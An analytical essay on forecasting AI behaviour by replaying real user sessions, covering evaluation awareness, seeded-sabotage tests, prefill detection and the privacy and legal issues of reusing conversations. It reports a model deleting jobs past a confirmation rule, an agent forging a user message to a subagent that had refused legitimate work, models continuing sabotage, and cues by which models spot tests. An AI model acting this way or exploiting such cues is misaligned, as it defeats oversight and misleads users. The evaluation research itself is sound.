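An edit can also change what a test measures, and a clumsy one could leave the model with no good answer. In one transcript from the Opus 5 audit, a user has asked the model to "clean up the batch". The session then resumes with a system message saying that any deletion needs the user's explicit confirmation in the current turn. Opus 5 considers the message, decides that the earlier request was explicit enough, and deletes 120 jobs. Anthropic counts this as reasoning past a clear rule, which seems right, because the model could have asked for confirmation. But the rule arrived after the request, so the test partly measures how a model reconciles two instructions that came in an awkward order.

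Contradictions may also make the model aware that it is in a test, and it isn't clear how that affects its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises Anthropic for linking signs of this awareness to a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts without estimating whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

A more basic problem with inserted misconduct is that a model that continues sabotage may be following the pattern of its apparent past behaviour, without any lasting inclination to sabotage. Language models tend to continue in the manner of the preceding text, and earlier experiments with flawed histories found that even harmless mistakes can carry over into later replies. The contrast between 7% with an inserted attempt and none without one fits this explanation. Even the concealment could be part of the pattern,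 if the inserted text already includes concealment. Anthropic said it was disappointed by how easily such text could manipulate Mythos Preview, but it considers this a fairly narrow weakness.

The text can't be the whole explanation, because models respond to it so differently. In the July results, Mythos 5 carried on about 100 times as often as Opus 5 in the same test. So the test does measure a property of the model, but that property may be closer to a willingness to go along with its earlier actions than to a wish to do harm.

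That willingness is worth knowing about in itself. The outside testers acknowledge in the Mythos Preview card that their test isn't a direct proxy for behaviour in deployment, since a model would first have to start an attempt. They defend the test because it shows whether a model that finds such an attempt in its history will report and repair it.

A model can also start from a bad history that it did not cause. In one case from Anthropic's internal monitoring, a subagent, a second copy of Fable 5.1 working under the first, refused to post a code review because the user hadn't directly ordered it. Fable 5.1 then tried to start a new subagent with a message written as if it came from the user, which falsely said that the user had written the review. A safeguard blocked the command. If it had gone through, the new subagent would have started from another agent's deceptive message, and it would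 have mattered a good deal whether it noticed.

For a model that starts the sabotage itself, the continuation rate could be far too *low*. Suppose that something about one session in 1,000 pushes a model strongly towards sabotage, and that in those sessions it starts an attempt and carries on 90% of the time. In all other sessions it never starts one, and it continues an inserted attempt 7% of the time. A tester who inserts attempts into random sessions will measure

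0.001 × 90% + 0.999 × 7% ≈ 7.1%,

although every real attempt has a 90% chance of continuing.

A developer can avoid inventing misconduct for the session history by using sessions in which the model, or a closely related one, actually began to misbehave, and cutting them just after the first bad step instead of just before it. Such sessions are rare, though, and the developer has only the ones that its monitoring caught.

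## Whether a model can tell a replay from live use

A replay predicts how a model will behave after release only if the model treats it like a real conversation. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, can make that prediction wrong. For example, a model that is honest only when it suspects a test could pass any number of replays and still deceive real users.

Testers have already met a mild form of the problem. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's account of tests of Claude Opus 4.6 by Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation. Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model showed so much awareness of testing that Apollo didn't expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments. OpenAI reports in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that its o3 model occasionally wrote "This looks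 like a test of alignment", and that such reasoning affected how often it misbehaved. During one stage of o3's training that included no alignment training, the share of alignment tests in which it reasoned this way rose from 2% to 20.6%.

### When the input is identical

No model, however capable or deceptive, can tell a replay from live use if the replay has the same settings and sends exactly the input that a live conversation would have sent. A language model's response depends on its input, its settings and chance, so every possible response has the same probability in both cases.

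The model doesn't have to believe the conversation is real for a replay to be useful. If a strange request makes the model suspect a test, the same request from a real user would also make it suspect one, so the suspicion is part of the behaviour the tester wants to forecast.

A model can still guess from how often each kind of input occurs. By Bayes' rule,

odds of a test, given the input = overall odds of a test × (frequency of the input in tests / frequency in live use).

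Suppose a company runs 200,000 replays alongside 100 million live conversations, so the odds that a given conversation is a replay are 1 to 500. If a placeholder such as CUSTOMER_A appears in 10% of replays but only 0.1% of live conversations, seeing one multiplies those odds by 100, to 1 to 5, which is a 17% chance that the conversation is a test.

The same rule applies to edited sessions, even when every word is plausible. Suppose a good opportunity to sabotage a safety project arises ten times a year in real work, and testers create 1,000 more. A model that assumes any such opportunity is a test will be right 99% of the time. Souly, Kirk and colleagues call this task-driven awareness in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), and distinguish it from awareness driven by an unrealistic environment. They think it may be unavoidable for dangerous tasks that nobody yet gives to models.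 A better simulator can't remove it, but testing on a random sample of ordinary conversations largely avoids it.

Even a random replay seldom reproduces the live input exactly. De-identification changes the text, saved memory may be missing, tool results may come from a simulator or a later date, and another model wrote the earlier replies.

### Three measurements of GPT-5.2

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 answer prefixes from its own ChatGPT conversations and compared these replays with real conversations and conventional tests. They had GPT-5.2 classify each transcript as real use or evaluation, and they also used two monitors. One searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test. The other searched for metagaming, OpenAI's term for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task itself. For example, a model that decides not to run forbidden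 code because somebody could inspect the conversation is metagaming, whether or not it thinks it is in a test.

| Measure | Real conversations | Replays | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test, when asked | 5.38% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Stated awareness of an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | Within 2.6× of the real rate | 0.84–76% |

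The classifier treated replays and real conversations almost alike. Many of the real conversations it classified as tests came from people who were informally trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments. Replays of those conversations should look like tests too.

Stated awareness was lower in replays than in real use. This is odd, because flaws in a replay should make a model more suspicious. Chance may explain part of the difference. In samples of 200,000, the rates would correspond to 14 cases in replays and 36 in real use, and by OpenAI's formula, chance could produce a ratio of only about 1.7. In samples of 50,000, chance could produce a ratio of 2.8, which is more than the observed 2.6.

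Fewer tool errors could also explain the low figure. A model may be more likely to mention a test when a tool fails, or when a file has changed since the model last read it. If the replays produced fewer of these surprises than ChatGPT does, the low figure would reflect a fault in the replays, which would be missing part of ordinary use.

These results are strong evidence that replays look far less like tests than conventional evaluations do. They are weaker evidence that a model can't tell a replay from live use at all. The classifier judged one transcript at a time and called very few of them tests, so it could have overlooked a slight difference that a side-by-side comparison would reveal. (OpenAI's discriminator for tool results did compare pairs, but only for coding agents.)

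The comparison was also the easiest, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. The closest check on a new model is the GPT-5.4 forecast, which used replays of GPT-5.2's conversations. It predicted stated awareness in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 2.2, down from 10.3 for GPT-5.2. This is one of the study's better forecasts, but it covers only suspicions GPT-5.4 wrote down.

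### Real sessions with new endings

Anthropic checked whether Claude Opus 4.8 could recognise the audit sessions that begin with real work and end with a few added turns. At the end of each transcript, Anthropic asked the model how likely it was that the session was a synthetic evaluation. The model could reason before giving its score. It scored four sets of transcripts:

- audit sessions that began with a real internal session and used real tools in a sandbox
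- audit sessions based on summaries of real sessions, in which the investigator model invented all the user messages and tool results
- other audit sessions that didn't use the Claude Code sandbox
- the 89 real sessions behind the first set

Anthropic turned the scores into ROC curves. Each point on a curve shows the share of tests that score above a given cut-off against the share of real sessions that do. If a cut-off of 70 catches 90% of the tests and wrongly flags 10% of the real sessions, the model is good at telling them apart. If it flags 50% of both, the model is guessing, and the curve runs along the diagonal. The area under the curve is the chance that a random test scores higher than a random real session, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

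Opus 4.8 easily separated the fully simulated sessions from the real ones but had more trouble with simulated sessions that began with real work. The curves are rough because there were only 89 real sessions. A false alarm rate of 10%, for example, would be uncertain by about six percentage points either way.

Anthropic found the first result concerning because it had worked hard to make its simulations realistic and relies on them for high-stakes situations it can't copy from its logs. It suspects that text written by a language model contains subtle stylistic and narrative clues that prompting can't easily remove.

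The better result for seeded sessions carries a large caveat, because nearly all of each transcript was real and may have outweighed the few artificial turns in the model's judgement. If 60 turns are genuine and three are not, a low score for the whole transcript is reasonable even if the last three look suspicious. But the model's behaviour in the test depends heavily on those three, so asking about the added turns alone would be a harder and more useful check. Anthropic also warns that a malicious model could easily pretend to fail by giving every session the same score.

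*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026), from Neo Research in Singapore, reports a similar test that didn't use company logs. Lim and Neo took 100 of the public coding sessions collected by Baumann and colleagues and had an auditor model continue each one for up to three exchanges. A judge model compared 90 of the results with other real sessions and picked the continuation as more realistic in 42% of comparisons. It picked the untouched source sessions in 43%, so the new endings barely affected the judge's choices. When the auditor invented the whole session, the judge picked it in 29% of comparisons.

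In 900 continuations, the tested models never stated outright that they were in a test. A scanner marked five of the continuations as unsure, along with one of the 100 real sessions. Three of the five came from a scenario in which the model can't write to a locked file, which fits the idea that tool errors raise suspicion. In one of those three, Kimi K3 raised the possibility that the lock was part of a test or sandbox. Kimi K3 also wrote that an identifier the auditor had invented looked like a "fake mocked value".

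In a study by Souly and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute tried to copy real sessions without reusing their text. A model summarised sessions in which the institute's staff had used Claude Code, and an evaluator model then acted out the same tasks with a simulated user and simulated tools. The tested models could barely tell these copies from the originals; the best, an early version of Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

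The institute later reported 68% for Opus 4.7 and 79% for both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic. If half of the transcripts were copies, a model would score 79% by recognising 58% of cases and guessing the rest. Newer models are probably better at this, though changes in the institute's method could account for some of the rise. The institute's own sabotage tests are even easier to recognise, and Opus 4.8 reliably distinguished them from real use.

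These copies kept only the task, whereas a replay keeps the original words. The 79% therefore shows how much a tester can give away by rewriting a conversation instead of reusing it, not how easily Opus 4.8 would recognise a replay.

Simulations can be made more realistic, but progress is slow. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues had the auditor write several versions of each message, revise them with advice from a copy of the tested model, and use the most convincing one. Opus 4.8 then judged the simulation more realistic than a real conversation in 7% of pairs, up from 2%. For the older Sonnet 4.6, the figure rose from 10% to 26%.

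### Replies that another model wrote

Even with a perfect log, a new model might notice that it didn't write the earlier replies. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) defines prefill awareness as a model's ability to recognise that somebody has inserted or changed its earlier output.

The researchers first asked models harmless questions, such as whether they preferred indie games or blockbusters, and kept the questions that a model answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text in which the model appeared to prefer the other option. Finally, they asked the model whether any of its earlier output had come from somewhere else.

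Claude Opus 4.5 recognised between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned text that it had really written. Balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on inserted and genuine text, was therefore between about

(9% + 100%) / 2 ≈ 55% and (35% + 100%) / 2 ≈ 68%,

where guessing would give 50%. The lowest rate was for a complete earlier reply, which is the kind of text that a replay contains. The highest was for inserted reasoning, and when the researchers gave the model more help, it recognised 95% of that.

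Recognition was much more common when the inserted text showed serious misconduct. In tests like the UK institute's, where the history already contains the start of a harmful plan, Opus 4.5 said that 88% of the histories were not its own. A low continuation rate could therefore mean that the model objects to the plan, or that it has worked out that somebody planted it. But the 88% has no control group, because the researchers couldn't readily get the model to produce such misconduct itself. The model might disown any history that bad, even one it had written.

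Models also deny writing text for reasons unrelated to who wrote it. On programming tasks, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim work as their own when it was successful, while Opus 4.6 denied writing almost everything, including most of its own successful work. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) also discusses models' tendency to claim text they judge to be better. A strong candidate model could therefore deny writing a weaker model's replies because they are poor, without recognising another author's style.

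Earlier research found little evidence that models can reliably recognize their own writing. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked models which of ten models had written a text, and they were right about 10% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the wider evidence as mixed, with some models clearly better than chance. Researchers who build tests of awareness have started to avoid the problem. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) collects new test transcripts from each model instead of showing it another model's old logs.

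A model that never identifies another model's text may still respond to it differently. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured entropy, the uncertainty in a model's choice of the next token:

H = −Σ p ln p,

where p is the probability of each possible token. With two tokens at 0.9 and 0.1, H is 0.33. At 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.67.

Five chat models from different developers read answers to the same 20 prompts, and each was more certain when reading its own answers than any other model's. The difference was close to zero for the smallest models tested and 0.1 to 0.4 for the largest, so at most it was about as big as the gap between those two examples.

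A less certain model picks unlikely tokens more often. A replay could therefore produce more unusual replies than live use, including more bad ones, even if the model doesn't detect the replay. G. and Lindsey didn't measure misbehaviour, and they used older models with simple prompts. The effect is probably smaller when GPT-5.4 reads text from GPT-5.2, a closely related model, than when Llama reads text from Qwen.

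### Clues left in the log

A tester can remove many of the other differences between a replay and live use. The examples below show how these differences might appear in the invoice session.

| Clue | What the candidate might see | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Old dates | The instructions give a date in March, but every message and file is from November | Set the clock to the date of the log |
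| Placeholders | CUSTOMER_A in the conversation and a real name in the invoice file | Use realistic invented names, and the same ones everywhere |
| Web results from the wrong time | A search for today's tax rate returns last year's, or a page newer than the conversation | Store search results with the log |
| Mismatched tools | The history contains calls to a tool that the candidate doesn't have | Restore the tool or choose another prefix |
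| The old model's name | The programmer thanks the recorded model by name | Change the name or choose another prefix |
| Hidden formatting | Invisible tags around earlier replies | Compare the raw request with a live one |

The last clue has distorted an experiment. Wang and colleagues' test software added tags to GPT-5.2's messages when it loaded saved conversations. The tags weren't visible to someone reading the conversation on a screen, but Opus 4.5 mentioned them when it explained why the messages weren't its own. Removing them substantially changed the results.

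Tools and instructions also strongly affect how realistic coding tests seem. When Anthropic gave an auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, the auditor's simulated sessions were judged more realistic than real ones in 32.8% of comparisons, up from 4.6%.

Some fixes create new clues that the session is a replay. Setting the clock back to November makes it consistent with the files, but a candidate model whose training data runs to January may have been trained on text about later events. Changing a customer's name throughout a project can break a test that checks for the original name.

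Live use has oddities too, so an odd detail doesn't always reveal a replay. People reopen old conversations, paste in text with the names removed, and switch models halfway through. By Bayes' rule, a detail is evidence of a replay only if it is more common in replays than in live use. A tester can check this by counting how often it appears in each. If 2% of live conversations and 2% of replays contain a gap of several months between messages, the gap doesn't help the model distinguish them.

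### What a model notices without being asked

Most of the high detection rates come from asking the model directly. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat the awareness a model states unprompted as a lower limit on its real awareness, and its ability to identify tests when prompted as closer to an upper limit. Asking directly tells the model what to look for, and asking it to compare two transcripts gives it evidence it never has in an ordinary conversation.

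Models can detect changes when asked to look for them, yet rarely mention them unprompted. Wang and colleagues replaced single replies in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models to find the changes. Opus 4.6 did best, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.80. When the researchers just told the models to continue, the models almost never mentioned the replaced reply, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did.

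G. and Lindsey found a possible reason in Llama. They could reverse the model's judgment about whether someone else had started its answer by altering its stored representation of the question, even after it had finished answering. This suggests that Llama compares an answer with its original plan only when it has to report on that answer. If other models work the same way, asking them whether someone else started their answer partly creates the awareness that the tester is trying to measure.

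How often Opus 4.8 says it might be in a test depends heavily on the situation. Anthropic reports that in the UK institute's tests of whether the model would start sabotage unprompted, it mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.3% of cases. When its history already contained a sabotage attempt, it did so in 1.2%. The second test is hardly more realistic than the first. But the reasoning inserted into that history is written as if the situation were real, and the model may be following that pattern.

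A model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognised one. In one of OpenAI's tests, which gives the model a reason to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% late in o3's capability training to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to act well for good reasons, or to leave its thoughts about graders out of its written reasoning. OpenAI was still working on a way to distinguish the two.

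To look for test awareness that Opus 4.8 did not state, Anthropic suppressed the internal activity it associates with recognising a test. The model's behaviour changed only modestly. If Anthropic suppressed the right activity, this is better evidence that test awareness had only a modest effect on behaviour than the fact that the model did not mention a test.

A model can also change its behaviour without recognising inserted text. In the experiment with games and other preferences, Opus 4.5 went back to its own choice in 28% of the cases with an inserted earlier reply, yet said it had written the inserted reply when asked. Across all the models and types of insertion, the ability to recognise inserted text had almost no correlation with the tendency to resist it (r = 0.08). So even if a model shows no sign of noticing a replay, it may not behave as it would in live use.

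A tester can measure how a clue affects behaviour without determining whether the model can tell a replay from live use. Suppose a tester takes 400,000 prefixes, leaves the placeholders in a random half, and puts realistic names in the other half. If the candidate misbehaves 80 times with realistic names and 40 times with placeholders, the placeholders are suppressing the behaviour, because chance would rarely produce a ratio above about 1.4 with counts of that size. The same experiment works for dates, tools and formatting. It would miss a model that behaves differently only when it has a rare chance to do serious harm.

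## Privacy and consent when conversations become test material

The placeholders that can reveal that a session is a replay are there to protect people. Suppose the invoicing program in the running example belongs to a physiotherapy clinic. Invoice 1047 then contains a patient's name, address and treatment, all of which entered the session when the agent ran the program. A settings file that the agent opened earlier contains the password for the clinic's payment system. The programmer uses a personal account and has not turned off the setting that lets the AI company use conversations to improve its models.

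### The session's route into a test set

| Stage | Who or what could see the session |
|---|---|
| Storage | Staff with access, hackers, courts, a future owner of the company |
| De-identification | Software that misses some details, and anyone who checks its work |
| Candidate model | An unreleased model, and any outside tool it sends text to |
| Grader | More models, which attach labels to the session |
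| Human review | Employees or contractors who read flagged cases |
| Retained test set | The same people as in storage, for as long as the set exists |
| Outside evaluation | A second organisation, with its own staff and security |

Williams and colleagues automatically removed account identifiers and identifying details from ChatGPT conversations before using them. Software like this always misses some details. If 200,000 conversations contain an average of two identifying details each, and the software catches 99% of them, 4,000 remain.

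Answering a prefix doesn't train the candidate model, so a replay can't make it repeat the patient's name to a stranger later, as training might. The model's tools are a bigger worry, because if it looks up the patient's address on the web, the address goes to a search company. Simulated tools avoid this but can mix people's data. OpenAI's simulator for employee coding sessions could search tool results from other conversations, so text from one employee's session could appear in a replay of another's.

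Grading creates more copies of a conversation. If a company tries five versions of a candidate model, and 20 graders like OpenAI's each process the whole conversation, one session produces five new replies and 100 gradings. People read very few of these. OpenAI's help page on consumer data lists four reasons authorised staff and contractors may read conversations: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support, to handle legal matters, and to improve models, unless the user has opted out. A tester who reads flagged replays presumably relies on the last reason.

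When outside evaluators are involved, a second group of people can read the conversations. Under its notice on model training, Anthropic can share personal data with partners for research and auditing, but only under Anthropic's instructions. This helps protect the people whose data is shared, but an auditor who can look at data only as the company instructs isn't fully independent.

A replay also creates text about a real person who never had that exchange. The candidate might speculate about the patient's injury. In a continued replay, a model writes the programmer's messages too, and a tester looking for failures might have the simulated programmer ask how to hide income from the tax office. Anyone who later found the file without an explanation could think the real programmer had made the request. Marking every generated turn as synthetic is an easy precaution. The grader's label can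 also do harm, because labeling a conversation "self-harm" makes a claim about the person in it that may be wrong.

### Why removing names is not enough

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) examined WildChat, a public collection of chats released with users' consent. The curators had already used rule-based software to remove personal information, but a second detector still found some in more than 70% of queries. That figure overstates the danger, because most of the hits were names of people and organisations, and many of the names came from stories. However, one string that the detector labelled as a passport number was a real passport number.

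The detector also missed sensitive details that aren't identifiers. Almost 15% of queries touched on a sensitive subject such as drug use or sexual preferences, often without a name. WildChat may contain more of these queries than ordinary chatbot logs do, since some people could have used its chatbot to hide their activity from OpenAI.

Much of the exposed material was about people other than the users. Users pasted in private emails and text messages word for word, including one about the price a named business contact had accepted. About half of translation requests contained personal information, presumably because people translate letters and documents. Like that business contact, the patient on invoice 1047 did not choose to use a chatbot and cannot change its settings.

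Code can also contain credentials. Everything the detector labelled as an international bank account number was something else, mostly access tokens for online services. A tool that searches for names will miss these tokens, but they may still give access to an account. Removing a token from the test set doesn't disable it, so somebody also has to tell the owner to cancel it.

Harmless details can identify a person in combination. Suppose a country has 40 million adults and the programmer's session reveals four facts.

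| Fact | Share of those remaining | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in a particular city | 1 in 100 | 400,000 |
| Writes software for a living | 1 in 50 | 8,000 |
| Works for a physiotherapy clinic | 1 in 400 | 20 |
| Started the job in March | 1 in 20 | 1 |

This assumes that the facts are unrelated, but combining facts can identify people in practice. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) describes an agent that did this with anonymised ChatGPT logs. It used location and employer to find a broad group of people, narrowed the group by research topics and publications, and correctly identified one person by matching events mentioned in the chats to a public career history. This was a single success, and the logs came from a research group with at most 12 possible users. However, the agent started its search from the clues, and the small number of possible users served to confirm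 the answer.

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 de-identified interviews with professionals about how they use AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of 24 interviews with scientists from this dataset to specific published works, using ordinary AI tools and a few plain-language prompts. Li got around the tools' safeguards by splitting the job into tasks that looked harmless.

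Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. Because nobody had published the true identities, they couldn't tell how many matches they had missed. They therefore generated 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to their web pages. The best models identified 47% to 48% of these people. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download, identified 15% to 28% without web search.

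People who advertise themselves online are unusually easy to find, so 48% is far too high an estimate for ordinary users. Wen and Li's findings on defences are more useful. They masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of transcripts that models could identify, and at least one model still succeeded on 85.3% of them. Replacing identifying facts with plausible false ones halved the average success rate, but some models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors. Instructing models to respect privacy cut the rate from 75.1% to 21.6%. However, in 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the model had already found it. A grader with web access could likewise find a user's name and leave it out of its report.

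An AI company can identify its users more easily because it has their earlier conversations. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, turned conversations into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then matched each anonymous conversation to the most similar one with a known author. They set the similarity threshold for a match to wrongly match no more than 10% of people who had no earlier conversations on file.

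| | Coding agent users | WildChat users |
|---|---|---|
| Known users matched at least once | About 50–75% | Up to about 10% |
| Random guessing | At most 5% | At most 1% |

The coding figure comes from only about 30 developers, so it could easily be off by 15 points. If half the people in an anonymous set are known users, a WildChat match at this threshold will be right at most about half the time (10% correct against 10% false), and a coding match at most 83% to 88% of the time. Someone trying to expose a particular WildChat user would need more evidence. But a developer's conversations evidently stay recognisable even after the researchers removed file paths, web addresses, usernames and project names. Using placeholders and rewriting the text in a uniform style made almost no difference, so the match probably depends more on what people work on than on how they write.

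### What users have agreed to

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out, and the opt-out covers only new conversations. If a user who has opted out rates a reply, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. Codex has a separate setting for the full environment, meaning the files around the conversation. OpenAI could therefore have permission to use the text of the invoice session but not the code, in which case a tester couldn't restore the repository.

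Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* describes a similar choice for its consumer plans. If users allow their data to be used, Anthropic keeps it for five years. Anthropic (2025) applied this period to new and resumed chats when introducing it, so resuming an old conversation brings it under the longer period.

| Account | Use for model improvement | How long the company keeps content |
|---|---|---|
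| ChatGPT, personal | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days; de-identified copies can stay |
| ChatGPT, Temporary Chat | No | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI's API | Only if the customer opts in | Up to 30 days by default in logs for detecting abuse |
| OpenAI's API with zero retention | Only if the customer opts in | Not after the request, with exceptions |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Yes, unless the user opts out | Five years if the user allows the use |
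| Claude Team and Enterprise | Separate commercial terms | Separate commercial terms |

Under its 2025 rules for the Gemini app, Google kept chats for up to three years if human reviewers had read them, even if the user deleted them. It disconnected these chats from the user's account. When users switched off activity saving, Google still kept their chats for up to 72 hours.

Safety is a common exception to these choices. ConductAtlas, a site that compares versions of company policies, recorded the Anthropic policy that took effect in July 2026. Under it, Anthropic used conversations flagged for safety review to improve its models and advance safety research, even if the user had opted out. The same policy made users responsible for having the right to share whatever they entered, so a programmer who entered a patient's information was responsible for having the right to share it.

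Zero retention has exceptions too. In its API documentation, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw it from specific customers for certain models, with written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI may then keep flagged content and have people read it. Even for customers who still have zero retention, OpenAI keeps images that might show child sexual abuse so that people can review them.

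### Whether "improvement" includes safety testing

OpenAI treats its model-improvement setting as permission for replays, and there is a good case for this reading. OpenAI tells users that their content helps improve its models' "general capabilities and safety", and a developer can't make a model safer without testing it. Anthropic lists safety testing among the uses of its training material. A replay is also arguably less intrusive than training, because the model doesn't retain the text, and most of these users have allowed training.

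One argument against testing models on users' conversations is that a user's choice about training may not extend to testing. OpenAI's privacy portal offers a button marked "do not train on my content", and someone who leaves it alone has made a decision about training. They may not expect the company to have an unreleased model write a new ending to their conversation, then grade the result for hate or sexual content. The resulting forecast helps the company decide whether to release the model rather than improving it directly, and that decision is commercial as well as about safety.

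With one setting for both training and testing, people also can't tell the company if they have the opposite preference. Someone may refuse to help train a commercial product but gladly let the company check whether the next model gives dangerous medical advice.

OpenAI's wording probably covers replays, and excluding everyone who opted out is the cautious way to apply it. Still, users may not have understood what they were permitting. A second setting, labelled "use my conversations to test new models for safety", would settle most of the argument, though some people would switch it off.

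### What European law requires

In Europe, companies may be able to use conversations as test material without consent. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* lists "legitimate interests" as the legal basis for improving models, including their safety. This basis doesn't require consent, but the company has to justify the use, and people have a right to object.

Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect personal data for specified, explicit purposes and prohibits later use that is incompatible with them. If the programmer's company said at the outset that it would use conversations to improve safety, a replay arguably falls within the original purpose. If not, the company has to weigh the factors listed in Article 6(4): the link between the old and new purposes, the context of collection, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences for the person,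 and safeguards such as encryption.

A forecast does fairly well on those factors. The new purpose is close to running the service, and a rate per 100,000 replies has no consequences for any one user. Article 5 of the GDPR also treats statistical work as compatible if it has proper safeguards, and the preamble describes such work as producing aggregate results that aren't used to make decisions about individuals. A forecast fits that description, but a test built around one person's disastrous session fits it less well because the tester wants to keep the session itself.

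In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, set out three steps for relying on legitimate interests when developing or deploying an AI model.

1. The interest must be lawful, clear and real. Preventing a harmful release easily qualifies.
2. The processing must be necessary, with no less intrusive way to achieve the same result. OpenAI can point out that public chats gave it less accurate forecasts, but it would also have to explain why it needed about 1.3 million conversations and not half as many.
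3. The person's rights must not outweigh the interest. This depends partly on what people can reasonably expect, and the Board warned that a mention in a privacy policy doesn't by itself create that expectation.

The third step is the hardest for replays, since few ChatGPT users are likely to have heard of them. It is even harder for the patient, who has no account and has probably never read the policy. Article 9 also prohibits using health data unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interest isn't one of them. A company could try to filter out medical conversations, but then it couldn't test how a model handles them.

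The GDPR applies only to personal data. Under its preamble, information is anonymous if nobody could identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used, taking account of cost, time and technology. Cheap AI agents make identification easier, so a set of conversations that was anonymous in 2023 may no longer be, especially if the company holding it also has the users' earlier conversations. OpenAI promises not to try to re-identify such data unless the law requires it. This is a real safeguard, but users then depend on OpenAI keeping its promise rather than on the text being too hard to trace to them.

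### Deleting a conversation from a frozen test set

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure in certain cases, such as after a successful objection. This can conflict with how testers prefer to work, which is to keep a test set fixed so that they can compare this year's model with last year's on identical prefixes.

When a ChatGPT user deletes a conversation, OpenAI removes it within 30 days unless it has already de-identified the conversation and separated it from the account. The exception makes practical sense because, without the link to the account, the company doesn't know which copy to delete. Article 11 of the GDPR suspends the person's rights in this situation unless they supply enough information to identify their data. A user who saved the text could provide a distinctive sentence to search for, but one who kept no copy probably couldn't. OpenAI could try to find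 the conversation by comparing writing and subject matter, but that would be re-identification, which it promises not to attempt.

There is also an exception for statistical work that erasure would make impossible or seriously impair. A few deletions rarely do that. Suppose users delete 2% of the conversations in a test set, and the candidate fails 50 times per 100,000 replies on those and 10 times on the rest. The rate for the full set is

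0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 50 = 10.8 per 100,000,

and after the deletions it is 10. Most forecasts have far larger errors.

The easiest solution is to replace the fixed set with new prefixes for each release. A company can run both the old and new models on them, then delete them. This takes more computing time, but OpenAI already recommends using recent conversations. The conflict remains for rare incidents, which a tester may want to keep for years because there are no new ones to replace them.

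### Other uses for stored conversations

A company can limit how it plans to use its logs, but it can't fully control what others do with them. In *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, a US magistrate judge ordered the company in May 2025 to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted themselves. The duty to keep new logs ended that September. The newspaper wanted evidence about copyright from the conversations of people who had nothing to do with the dispute, and in November 2025 the judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million of them in de-identified form. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

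OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described the risk himself. Pham and colleagues quote him as saying that in a lawsuit OpenAI "could be required to produce" sensitive chats.

A company that goes bankrupt may also sell its users' conversations. Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of its users' chats (TechSpot, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, 2026). In December, the company announced that a buyer had won the auction for its platform, subject to court approval, and would also receive its user data, except data from users under 18 (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*). OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve the right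 to transfer personal data in a bankruptcy.

Neither case involved a replay, and both companies would have had logs even if they had done no safety testing. But a test set makes the problem worse if conversations stay in it longer than the product needs them. De-identification can make disclosure less harmful, but it can also make disclosure more likely, as it was part of the justification for handing over the 20 million chats.

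### How redaction changes the test

Thorough redaction may remove details that the test needs. Suppose the software replaces all amounts in the invoice session with AMOUNT. The candidate can no longer see that the total is a cent too high, and it will probably ask for the figures. A grader would record that reply as honest, even though the programmer's original session had no missing figures.

Removing private data does the most damage to tests of how a model treats such data. A recorded session might include a settings file with a working password, which a careless agent might use without permission. If the password has been replaced with the word SECRET, even a careless agent will pass because it has nothing to misuse. Similarly, a model can't leak a patient's name that has been removed.

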